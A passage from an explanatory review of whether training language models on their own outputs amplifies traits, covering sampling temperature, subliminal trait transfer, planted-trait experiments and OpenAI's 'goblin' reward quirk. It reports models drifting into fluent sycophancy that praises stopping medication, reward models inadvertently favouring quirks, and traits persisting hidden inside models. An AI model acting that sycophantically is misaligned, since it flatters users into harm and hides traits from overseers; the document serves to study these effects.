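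They tested the theory mainly on models that learned from examples in their prompts, with no change to their weights. In one task, a model was given examples of which sets of objects switched on a light, inferred a rule about each object, and wrote new examples for the next round. There were 243 possible rules. Over successive rounds, the models came to assign almost all the probability to a single rule, and this happened faster at lower temperatures.

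To see whether a bias would grow, the researchers renamed one object "screen" and added a sentence to the prompt about turning off the screen after the experiment. They tried six versions to create biases of different strengths. When the examples gave only weak evidence against the bias, five of the six versions ended with near certainty that the screen was "off". The sentence was in the prompt in every round, which fits the mathematics, in which every learner has the same prior, but also means that text from outside the model favoured the same answer each time.

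The strength of the effect also varied between models. In a related test without an interaction step, the final rule had the screen "off" in 90% of runs with Claude 3 Haiku and 20% with Mixtral-8x7B. A rule chosen at random would have it "off" a third of the time, so Mixtral showed no sign of amplifying the bias.

Another task comes closer to a closed loop. A model saw 20 acronyms and wrote 20 more, which became its examples in the next round. The researchers called acronyms that were common words "easy". The figures below show the share of easy acronyms in the starting set and at the end, with no filtering of the outputs.

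| Share of easy acronyms | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| End | 44% | 94% | 93% | 98% | 96% |

Here a trait grew strongly without a reward or a filter. But the researchers chose the starting examples, and most of them were probably harder than the ones the model would have written unprompted. The model's preference for common words could have pulled the share back up to its usual level. To show that the loop exaggerated this preference, one would need to compare the final share with the share the model produces when it sees no examples.

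Ren and colleagues also trained the weights of Meta's Llama-2-7B using DPO. In each round, the model wrote several responses, another language model ranked them by helpfulness, and training favoured the best over the worst. The responses became much longer, but they grew more slowly when the researchers told the ranking model to prefer concise answers. Because the ranking model's instructions affected the length, this experiment cannot show that the loop lengthened the responses by itself.

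### Ten rounds with larger models

Guo and colleagues ran a more direct test by retraining the weights of two models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and including a condition with no filter. Each of the ten restarted rounds used 50,000 passages written by the current model. They repeated each condition five times, so undirected drift is unlikely to explain consistent changes.

Their main prediction concerned compositionality, the tendency to express similar meanings with similar sentence structures. Research on human language suggests that two pressures shape it, learners' preference for simple languages and speakers' need to tell different things apart. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with simulated learners who name four objects. With imitation alone, the learners came to give every object the same name, which is the simplest possible language. When they also had to identify objects from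 their names, they settled on a systematic language, with one symbol for colour and another for shape.

Guo and colleagues expected language models to become more systematic at first, as simplification removed irregularities, and then less systematic, as it removed useful distinctions. They measured compositionality as the correlation between how much sentences differ in meaning and how much they differ in structure. The results for LLaMA-2 were as follows.

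| Compositionality | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 7 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Quality filter | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Mistral peaked in the same round. To check whether the early rise came only from removing errors in messy web text, the researchers started more runs from artificial text with completely regular grammar. Compositionality still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. A random filter made little difference, and compositionality again ended at 0.33.

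Stopping the unfiltered loop after three rounds would have suggested amplification, but the full ten rounds showed decay. This result also conflicts with the idea that a bias grows steadily until it dominates. Guo and colleagues suggest that training the weights can temporarily reorganise language in a more systematic way, and that learning from examples in a prompt would not.

Another trait, the use of regular verb forms, did grow steadily. Their share in a fixed set of English verbs rose from 62% to 87%, and German and Turkish also became more regular. Regular forms replaced rare irregular ones first. By the third round, "wringed" was replacing "wrung", but "went" still appeared in 94% of suitable contexts after ten rounds. The quality filter slowed this change, but the share of regular forms still rose to 71%.

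This is the best evidence in these studies that a model's own learning bias can amplify a trait. The sampling temperature of 0.8 does not easily explain it, because a low temperature increases the share of whichever form is already more common, which for a verb like "wring" is the irregular form.

The speed of the change is harder to reconcile with the simple Bayesian model. If each passage counts as one observation, closing even half the gap to the prior in ten rounds would require a prior equivalent to about 3,600 passages. Fine-tuning may well leave a model with a prior this strong. But in that case the original model's own rate of regular forms matters, because growth well beyond it would need some form of exaggeration. The finding also comes from a single study of two fairly small models, and grammar may behave differently from flattery or political slant.

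### Sampling at a low temperature

A closed loop can amplify a trait more simply through sampling, without any bias in learning. When a model samples at a temperature below 1, its most likely tokens become even more frequent in its outputs. The next model learns these exaggerated frequencies and exaggerates them again in its own outputs.

For a choice between two options, the effect is easy to calculate. The odds of an option with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each round of sampling at temperature *T* multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 1/*T*. If every model copies the frequencies in its training data exactly, then after *k* rounds

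log(*p*ₖ/(1 − *p*ₖ)) = (1/*T*)^*k* × log(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)).

The next table uses a temperature of 0.7.

| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | 70% | 77% | 84% | 92% |
| 10% | 4% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.0002% |

At a temperature of 1, neither share would change on average. At 0.7, the common habit's share approaches 100% and the rare habit disappears, so the same setting causes both amplification and a loss of variety. With more than two options, a habit can grow without a majority. If one greeting has a 40% share and two others have 30% each, the first reaches about 73% after five rounds at 0.7.

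Other common settings have similar effects. In nucleus sampling, the program keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability, and discards the rest. Guo and colleagues set this total at 95%, so in a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 96% and 4%, the rarer one would disappear in a single round.

These calculations probably overstate the effect on complex traits. Temperature acts on individual tokens, and a flattering answer involves many of them. There may be no single token that determines whether an answer is flattering or honest, so the formula may not apply directly to the share of flattering answers.

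The formula also assumes that each model fully adopts the frequencies in its data. In restarted training, a model may end up between the data and its original habits. If it moves halfway towards the data each time, the 60% habit reaches about 65% after five rounds and levels off at 66%. In continued training, each round starts from the previous round's model instead of the original, so the sharpening can build up.

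Guo and colleagues varied the sampling temperature and found that compositionality peaked in the second round at a temperature of 0.5 and in the fourth at 1. Because it also rose and fell at 1, a low temperature was not the only cause, though it did speed up the process. How researchers sampled the outputs matters for any report of a growing trait, including those on GPT-2's political slant and on gender bias.

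### Better test scores without a checker

Low-temperature sampling could also explain why a model might improve after training on its own unchecked answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each. The model answers 70 of them correctly 60% of the time and the other 30 correctly only 10% of the time, so its average score is 45%. After five rounds of training on answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, it would score about 64%, because it would give its most likely answer almost every time, and that answer is right for 70 of the questions. It would also almost never answer the other 30 correctly.

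The training would have added no new knowledge, because the original model could already score 70% by always giving its most likely answer. A fair test of self-training should therefore compare the new model with the original run at its best sampling settings, and check whether the new model still finds the rarer correct answers when it has several attempts.

Ren and colleagues argue that repeated self-training could have an advantage over lowering the temperature. A very low temperature removes variety from everything a model writes. Training might instead lead the model to use a good general approach consistently while still varying its wording. This is plausible, but it depends on the model already favouring the good approach. If it slightly favours a bad one, the same process makes the model worse.

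Unchecked self-training does not reliably raise scores, since both OLMo-2 models' scores fell. Their general text may have contained fewer useful answers to reinforce than solutions to test questions would.

### Whether the push comes from inside the loop

One can object that the loop only reveals what people had already put in, rather than amplifying traits by itself, because developers choose the architecture and the temperature, and human text shapes the original model. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* considers a similar objection to research on human languages, that simulated learners may only produce structure that their learning methods already contain. It answers that the amount of data passed between learners also affects how the languages evolve.

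The objection is largely right for learners who sample from their posteriors. They end up with the distribution the prior specified, and the amount of data affects only how long this takes. Repetition has a larger effect on learners who pick the most probable hypothesis. In the two-language example, preferences of 51% and 94% lead to the same near-universal language, so the way the chain works, rather than the strength of the preference, determines how strong the result is.

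People choose the temperature too, but its effect depends on the model's existing habits. A setting of 0.7 would strengthen flattery in a model that usually flatters and bluntness in one that is usually blunt, whereas a reward for flattery would push both toward flattery. A developer could therefore remove every reward and filter and still amplify a common habit by collecting training data at the settings that make a chatbot's answers look best.

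The prior is a harder case. In restarted training, every round begins from the original model, which carries what it learned from human text. Nothing new enters, so the loop still counts as closed, but the steady pull comes from this fixed starting point as much as from the model's latest outputs. Continued training avoids this problem because it does not return to the original weights. But nothing would make an ideal Bayesian learner drift under continued training, so any growth in a trait would have to come from the sampling settings or from biases in how neural networks learn.

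## The case that copying preserves or weakens a trait

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) penalise a model for giving too little probability to the text in its training data. The penalty grows if the model uses a phrase more often than the data do, because that leaves less probability for everything else, and it also grows if the model uses the phrase too rarely. Imitation therefore does not push a model beyond the level it is copying.

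Suppose that a share *q* of the training answers contain the phrase and the model uses it with probability *p*. The average penalty, or loss, is

*L*(*p*) = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If *q* is 30%, the loss is 0.611 at *p* = 30%, 0.632 at 40% and 0.639 at 20%, so training pushes a model that is above 30% back down. In continued training on a model's own fairly sampled outputs, *q* is the model's current rate, apart from sampling error. Training then has no direction in which to push the trait.

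In restarted training, the trait may even weaken, because each new model may end up between the original model and the data. Suppose researchers plant a trait, raising its share from 5% to 60%, and each later round moves the share 80% of the way from the original model's 5% to the level in the data. Over the next five rounds, the share falls to 49%, 40%, 33%, 28% and 23%.

This argument assumes that the outputs are fair samples and that training adds no systematic error. Real loops meet both conditions only approximately, so it matters how quickly small errors add up.

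### Sampling and always taking the likeliest label

Taori and Hashimoto (2022) calculated a limit on this growth in *Data Feedback Loops*. Each round of their loop adds *m* examples labelled by humans and *k* labelled by the current model to the dataset, then trains a new model on everything collected so far. They call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in the model's labels is, on average, within δ of the bias in its training data.

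They illustrate this with photographs of women who work in healthcare. Two thirds are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always picks the likeliest label labels all of them nurses. This is the most accurate strategy, but it raises the share of nurses in the data from 67% to 100% in one step. A model that samples its labels labels a random two thirds of them nurses, so the next dataset has the same proportions as the last.

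For a consistently calibrated method whose error does not grow with the dataset, they prove that the bias can never move further from its original level than

(*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ,

however many rounds the loop runs. If the model labels 80% of the new examples, the limit is 5δ, so an error of one percentage point could grow to at most five.

The guarantee depends on new human labels in every round, and the limit becomes infinite as *m* approaches zero. The same reasoning gives a weaker result for a closed loop. If every error points in the same direction, then under replacement the bias can grow by δ in each round. Under accumulation it grows more slowly, to at most about 3.3δ by the time the dataset is ten times its original size. Fair sampling removes one cause of growth, but a small, steady learning bias could still amplify a trait, as the regular verb forms in Guo and colleagues' experiment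 may show.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on images and text. They first trained an image classifier on a dataset in which half of the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share of pictures it classified as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The classifier always picked the most likely label, but its predictions still resembled random samples. Earlier research had found that networks that fit their training data almost perfectly tend to behave this way, because their mistakes follow the proportions in the data.

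A model that labelled people in photographs was much less stable. In activities where about 70% of the people in the dataset were women, the model predicted women 90% of the time after its first training on human labels, and 97% after 16 rounds. Most of the increase therefore came before the model had seen any of its own labels. In activities with mostly men, the predictions shifted towards men.

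In the text experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to complete sentences, restarting from the pretrained model in each round. They compared nucleus sampling, which approximates a fair draw from the model's distribution, with beam search, which searches for a highly probable completion. The table shows the change over 13 rounds.

| | Nucleus sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions | 14.5% → 14.5% | 14.5% → 11.5% |
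| Quotation marks per completion | 0.4 → 0.6 | 2.5 → 5.7 |

Beam search more than doubled the number of quotation marks, taking it past the limit the theory predicted. It also made the completions less toxic, so always favouring likely text does not strengthen every unwanted trait. With nucleus sampling, the number of quotation marks rose slightly and toxicity ended at its starting level.

To check this explanation, the researchers trained the beam-search model for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its training text and would behave more like a sampler. Quotation marks then increased by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.3. This supports the explanation, but the longer training is hardly a practical remedy because it raised the model's perplexity on new text from 32 to 599.

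### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even after every visible example of the trait has been removed from the data. Alex Cloud and his co-authors showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the cat more often than it did before fine-tuning.

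Cloud and his co-authors attribute this to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A trait corresponds to a small change in the teacher's weights. When the student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, even outputs unrelated to the trait, its weights tend to move partly in the same direction. According to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), this theory assumes a single training step from the shared starting weights. That step brings the student closer to the teacher, but the theory gives no reason to expect the student to end up with more of the trait than the teacher had.

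Later experiments also found some transfer between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no such preference. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students named the animal with a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and were pretrained on data in a different order, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. In a self-consuming loop, teacher and student are usually the same model, so traits may pass more easily from a model to its own successor than to an unrelated model.

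The effect may also depend on the training method. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a small Pythia model even when they trained all its weights.

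A student does not always copy its teacher's preference exactly. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much each student's preferences for 30 colours, cities or animals grew. In 678 of 900 cases, another preference grew more in relative terms than the teacher's own. A teacher that preferred emerald, for instance, could strengthen its student's preference for green more than for emerald. Researchers who track only the original trait could therefore record decay while a related trait grows.

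All of these experiments stop after one round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes this difference from research on collapse and recommends testing whether traits survive repeated distillation. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned three copies to prefer owls and had each continue 30,000 number sequences. They then removed every output that contained words, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and repeated this for ten rounds.

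At the start, all three models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The average fell to 55.6% after the first round and 21.1% by the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The rate could not rise in the first round because it was already 100%, but it could have risen in later rounds and instead kept falling. The researchers had chosen two of the three chains because an unusually large share of their outputs passed the filter, so traits may typically fade faster.

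Vo and colleagues also looked for the trait inside the models by measuring how far each model's internal activity had shifted from the original model's, in the direction in which the owl-loving models had shifted. In one of the later layers, about 58% of the shift remained after ten rounds. When they removed the standard instruction that had accompanied every training example, the tenth-round models stopped mentioning owls, but the internal shift was still present. A trait can therefore remain inside a model even when it no longer appears in the model's answers, at least in some contexts.

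### Seven planted traits

The most direct test of whether copying amplifies a trait is the study by Roe and colleagues, which used data that openly displayed the trait. They chose seven traits:

- bliss, a mystical and emotional tone
- misalignment, represented by reckless financial advice
- hopelessness
- "lucky", a superstitious optimism
- sycophancy
- pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia
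- misanthropy

The researchers trained a seed model on a small set of examples of the trait, then ran the loop mainly as restarted training. The prompts came from outside the loop, but nothing rewarded the trait or selected responses that showed it, so the loop was nearly closed. They varied the number of seed examples and the number of responses per round. For each trait, they aimed for seed models in which its starting strength ranged from barely noticeable to very strong.

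OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 test questions per trait, rating each answer from 1 to 100 for the trait and separately for coherence. To make the scores less erratic, the researchers averaged the scores that GPT-4o-mini might plausibly have given, weighting each by its probability. As before, a run counted as amplification if the trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth round or later.

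The SFT experiments mainly used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The prompts were requests for advice about work, health and everyday decisions. Most traits faded or stayed level. The "lucky" trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 responses per round, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Two more examples of a trait seem unlikely to reverse a real tendency to amplify it.

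Larger datasets preserved traits better but did not amplify them. With 250 or 1,000 responses per round, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in a longer experiment with enough seed examples the trait lasted for at least 20 rounds. This is what the imitation argument predicts. More data reduces both random drift and how much of the trait is lost in each round, so the copy is fairly accurate.

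Roe and colleagues repeated the test with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), in which models train on free-form documents instead of answers. SDF is a small-scale substitute for pretraining on web text. They tested bliss, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia on four models with 1 to 32 billion weights. A trait grew in only 12 of the 270 trials. In the clearest examples, with Qwen3-32B, a trait grew when each round used 30 documents but stayed level or faded with 50.

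Chance alone could produce many increases with so little data. If each of 30 documents either shows a trait or doesn't, and every model copies the proportion exactly, a trait that starts at 40% will be at least 15 points higher after five rounds in about a fifth of runs. Some trials used more documents, and scores on a scale vary less than yes-or-no outcomes, so this is only a rough comparison. Still, an amplification rate of 4.4% could occur without any tendency for training to strengthen traits.

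SDF run as continued training on Qwen3-4B-Instruct also produced no significant growth in traits. Continued training removes the pull of the original model, which might otherwise have hidden a tendency to amplify. Traits did grow reliably under continued preference training, but that method also pushes the model away from rejected responses, so it does more than copy.

### The runs in which a trait grew

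To find out whether the rare increases were due to chance, Roe and colleagues repeated some of the runs with new random numbers. When they kept the same seed model, the increase came back in 0 of 10 reruns for one "lucky" case and 5 of 10 for one sycophancy case. When they also retrained the seed model, it never came back in either case. The table covers all the reruns, including those from other settings.

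| Trait | Amplified, same seed model | Amplified, retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness, restarted training | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued training | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The last column is weak evidence that amplification is a fluke, because many of the retrained seed models never acquired the trait. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples took the seed model from the lowest of the researchers' five target levels to the middle one, and two more examples took it past the highest. When a few examples make this much difference, retraining with different random numbers can leave the seed model with almost no trait. Those reruns show that the trait was hard to plant, but they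 are little help in judging whether it would have grown once it was there.

The reruns with the same seed model are more informative, and their results differ greatly between traits. For traits other than hopelessness, the increase recurred in 7 of 110 reruns, or about 6%. Hopelessness grew in 36 of 60, too often to be random drift. In some of the original runs, its score rose to between 83 and more than 99, although the models had scored below 5 before the researchers planted the trait. So for at least some seed models, a loop with no reward or filter did strengthen a trait, in both restarted and continued training.

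However, the increase was partly a form of collapse. The larger model eventually apologised over and over, or repeated that it had tried everything. The smaller one repeated single tokens or the user's question. In a "lucky" run that reached nearly the maximum score, the responses were mostly strings of emojis associated with luck. The judge counted these as extreme luckiness, although few people would call such a model more superstitious. Roe and colleagues found a similar loss of coherence in most of the SFT and SDF runs that amplified a trait. They suggest that this naturally limits amplification, because people would easily notice a model that can no longer hold a conversation.

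Sycophancy is an important exception. It kept growing only with particular combinations of seed examples and responses per round, but in those runs the answers became repetitive praise while remaining fluent on the surface. They included praise for plans to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils, and never advice against them. Loss of coherence is therefore not a dependable warning sign for a trait that consists of agreeing with people in smooth, formulaic sentences.

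### How much the study could have missed

Twelve is a small number of questions for measuring a trait. If scores typically vary by 30 points between questions, the average over 12 questions has a standard error of almost nine points. Using the same questions in every round removes much of this error from comparisons between rounds, but it cannot show whether the trait grew in situations the questions do not cover.

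The 15-point threshold is meant to exceed the noise, but it also misses slow growth. A trait that gained two points per round would be 12 points higher after six rounds and would not count, although it would be 40 points higher after 20. Seed models that already scored above 85 could not gain 15 points. Slow growth is less likely for bliss, because its longer, 20-round runs would have revealed it.

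The criterion can also produce false positives, because it uses the highest score from the fourth round onwards. One unusually high round is enough to meet it, even if the score falls in the next. If the noise in each comparison had a standard deviation of seven points, about 5% of six-round runs with no real change would count as amplification. That is close to the rate in the SDF trials, though the actual noise may differ.

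The datasets are a larger limitation. Most runs used between a few dozen and a thousand examples per round, while developers train on millions or more. Roe and colleagues saw little benefit from increasing the data tenfold or a hundredfold, but acknowledge that this may not hold for pretraining. But they also chose open-ended prompts that gave traits room to appear, which in their experience made amplification more likely. A developer who trains on a model's answers to coding questions would probably see less amplification.

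### Whether the decay is convergence to a prior

In restarted training, a chain of Bayesian learners moves towards the original model's level of a trait. This convergence predicts decay whenever the trait is stronger in the data than in the original model, although Guo and colleagues cite it as a reason to expect amplification. Roe and colleagues planted traits that their original models mostly lacked or showed only moderately, so the theory would predict decay, although they do not present their results as a test of it.

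The effect of dataset size fits as well. In the flattery example, each round preserves a fraction *n*/(*n* + *s*) of the gap between the trait's current share and its original level, where *n* is the number of examples and *s* is the strength of the prior, measured in examples. If *s* were 20, a loop with 30 examples per round would keep about 5% of a planted trait after six rounds, and one with 1,000 would keep 89%. This pattern resembles the decay in small runs and the maintenance in large ones.

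This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because incomplete training predicts the same pattern. Fine-tuning on 30 examples involves few updates and leaves a model close to its starting weights, whether or not it behaves like a Bayesian learner. Planting unusually low sycophancy in a model that is normally somewhat sycophantic could separate convergence from a general loss of traits. Convergence predicts that sycophancy would rise back to its usual level, whereas a process that only weakens traits would leave it low.

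Two results fit the simple Bayesian rule poorly. The rule implies that a planted trait loses a constant fraction of its remaining strength in each round, but in the owl experiment the loss slowed from about 14% per round in the first half to about 7% in the second, although these rates are noisy. The growth of hopelessness is a bigger problem, because those models moved away from their original level instead of towards it. Self-reinforcing repetition seems to explain that case better than any prior preference for despair.

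If the original model's pull explains most of the decay, the reassuring results apply mainly to planted traits. Restarted training would probably preserve a habit the original model already has, such as a moderate tendency to flatter.

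## The case that an outside signal drives the drift

In practice, a model rarely trains on everything an earlier model wrote. People post the answers they like, developers filter the text they collect, and reward models score responses before the next model trains on them. If plain imitation mostly preserves or weakens a trait, this selection is a likely cause when a trait grows. Self-training would then pass the stronger trait to the next model, where selection could strengthen it again.

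### How choosing changes what the next model copies

Damien Ferbach and his co-authors analysed this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. One of their examples is Midjourney, an image generator that produces four pictures for each request and lets the user enlarge a favourite. A public dataset called JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures. A model that trains on it gets no scores and never sees the rejected pictures, so it only imitates the pictures that people chose.

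In the mathematical version, users see *K* outputs from the current model and pick one for the next training set. Each output *x* has a reward *r*(*x*), which represents how much users like it, and they pick it with a probability proportional to exp(*r*(*x*)). If the next model reproduces its training data exactly, then

*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) × *H*ₜ(*x*),

where *p*ₜ(*x*) is the probability of the output in round *t*, and *H*ₜ(*x*) is *K* times the average chance that users pick it over *K* − 1 random rivals from the same model. With two options, an output that wins half of its comparisons keeps its probability, and one that wins 55% of them becomes 10% more common.

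Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(*r*) rises in every round, by an amount at least proportional to its variance. The rise stops only when all the outputs have the same reward. By then the model produces only the outputs users like best among those it could produce at the start. This kind of selection strengthens whatever users prefer and reduces variety, but it cannot introduce a trait that the model never shows.

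The result is closely related to RLHF, which usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model so that the reward doesn't distort it too much. When users choose from a very large number of outputs, *t* rounds of picking and copying produce exactly the same model as RLHF with a weight of 1/*t* on that penalty. Developers who never build a reward model may therefore still end up training on their users' preferences.

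### A small preference over many rounds

Suppose that a share *p* of outputs has some trait, users choose between two outputs at a time, and an output with the trait beats one without it with probability *w*. The chosen output has the trait if both options have it, or if only one has it and wins. The share in the next round is therefore

*p*′ = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w* = *p* + (2*w* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*).

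The table shows the expected share for a trait that starts in 10% of outputs.

| Win rate | Start | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 30 | Round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 55% | 10% | 15% | 23% | 44% | 68% | 86% |
| 60% | 10% | 22% | 43% | 85% | 98% | over 99% |

If the trait wins 55% of its comparisons, its share passes half in round 23. At 50%, its expected share stays the same, although individual runs still drift by chance. In the earlier example of a pet phrase in 100 answers, one loop in ten ended by chance alone with the phrase in every answer. If the phrase won 55% of its comparisons, roughly 85% of loops would end that way.

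A preference this slight is hard to notice at first. One round raises the share from 10% to 10.9%, and a developer would need about 9,000 answers from each model before a difference of that size exceeded the usual margin of error. The share grows faster when users have more outputs to choose from. If they had the same relative preference for the trait but chose from a very large number of outputs, its share would pass half in round 11.

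These figures assume perfect copying. If restarted training moves each new model only 80% of the way from the original model to the selected data, a trait that appears in 10% of the original model's outputs levels off at about 15% with a win rate of 55%, and at 25% with a win rate of 60%. A preferred trait could therefore spread to nearly all outputs in continued training but barely increase in restarted training. Keeping human text in the mix limits the drift in a similar way.

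### Preferences that favour a trait indirectly

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, a simulated user picked 2,500 of them, and the model trained on those. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed a plane, planes dominated the generated images within ten rounds.

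They then rewarded images according to the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever that guess was. This reward targeted no particular class, but the proportions of the ten classes became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A trait can therefore become more common without anyone wanting it, if it tends to occur in outputs that people or reward models rate highly for another reason. This also means a developer cannot rule out selection just by checking that no reward targets the trait.

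### The goblins in ChatGPT

A case OpenAI described in April 2026 fits this pattern. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics and included "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check because a safety researcher had come across a few of them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, but a larger one followed with GPT-5.4.

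OpenAI then found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had selected a personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt, the instructions given to a model before the user's request, told the model to be a playful mentor who used humour to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

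The prompt alone could account for some of this, so OpenAI looked at the training. During reinforcement learning, the company had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style. Its researchers compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and found that this reward scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. In rewarding playfulness, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded goblin metaphors too.

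The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. The increase was less even across ChatGPT's selectable personalities. According to Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem*, which reproduces a chart from OpenAI, mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881.4% in Nerdy, 737.3% in Quirky and 452.9% in Cynical. They barely changed or fell slightly in Professional and Efficient. The habit therefore seems to have spread mainly to personalities whose style suits mentions of goblins.

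OpenAI suggests that training the model on its own outputs strengthened the tic. Rewarded outputs contained the tic, so the model produced it more often. Some of the model's outputs were then used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which made the model even more likely to produce it. OpenAI found many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

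### What the goblin case can prove

The audit is good evidence that the reward favoured creature words. If the words had made no difference to the reward, we would expect outputs containing them to score higher in about half of the datasets. But the 76.2% figure doesn't measure how large the advantage was in each dataset. OpenAI was also describing its own product, and its account contains no controlled comparison. Measuring how much the reward contributed to the drift would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without.

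The later history does not fill this gap. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. They would have fallen even if the model had not changed. Moving the Nerdy users to an average of the other styles would by itself cut the total by about two thirds, because those users would no longer have the prompt that encouraged the mentions.

GPT-5.5 seems at first to be a better test. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* reports that people using it for programming noticed that it kept calling bugs gremlins and goblins. This could be a sign that the habit was now sustaining itself through the reused outputs.

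However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The personality's reward may still have been used in training even though the personality was absent from the finished product, and the SFT data still contained the creatures. The increase could have come from the reward, the data, both, or an unrelated change between the two models. The case shows that a rewarded quirk can persist and grow across several models when developers reuse outputs, but not how much of the growth came from the reuse.

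Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested one step of this explanation under controlled conditions: whether a habit trained with one system prompt spreads to others. They used SFT to teach small open models to say "goblin" with a single system prompt, then measured how often the word appeared with that prompt and with others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Llama-3.1-8B said "goblin" in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and in 50.5% with others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, which is closer to Nerdy, the habit mostly stayed with that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than with others.

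When the researchers first taught the model to say "goblin" with no system prompt, and then taught it again with a persona prompt, the average gap over three such prompts fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Part of this fall is unsurprising, because the first stage had already taught the model to use the word generally. But Zhao and colleagues also report that the second stage strengthened the habit about equally under different prompts. In ChatGPT, goblins in ordinary SFT data might similarly have helped a later reward for one personality to affect all the others. The effects of reward and reuse would then depend on each other, and no one could divide the increase neatly between them. However, the goblin experiments involved only one or two stages of imitation, without a reward or a repeated loop.

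### When users change along with the model

The discussion so far has treated users' preferences as fixed. But a model may also change what its users believe, and may then be trained on data that reflects their new beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could leave a whole population certain of something false.

In the paper's mathematical model, a group of users and an AI adviser try to estimate an unknown quantity. At each step, every user takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement, combines it with the adviser's latest announcement, and reports the resulting belief to the adviser. The adviser then combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result. Users treat this announcement as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become overconfident, and the adviser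 learns from their overconfident beliefs.

Let *n* be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the adviser gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the adviser's. The group settles on a false value with certainty if

*n* × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

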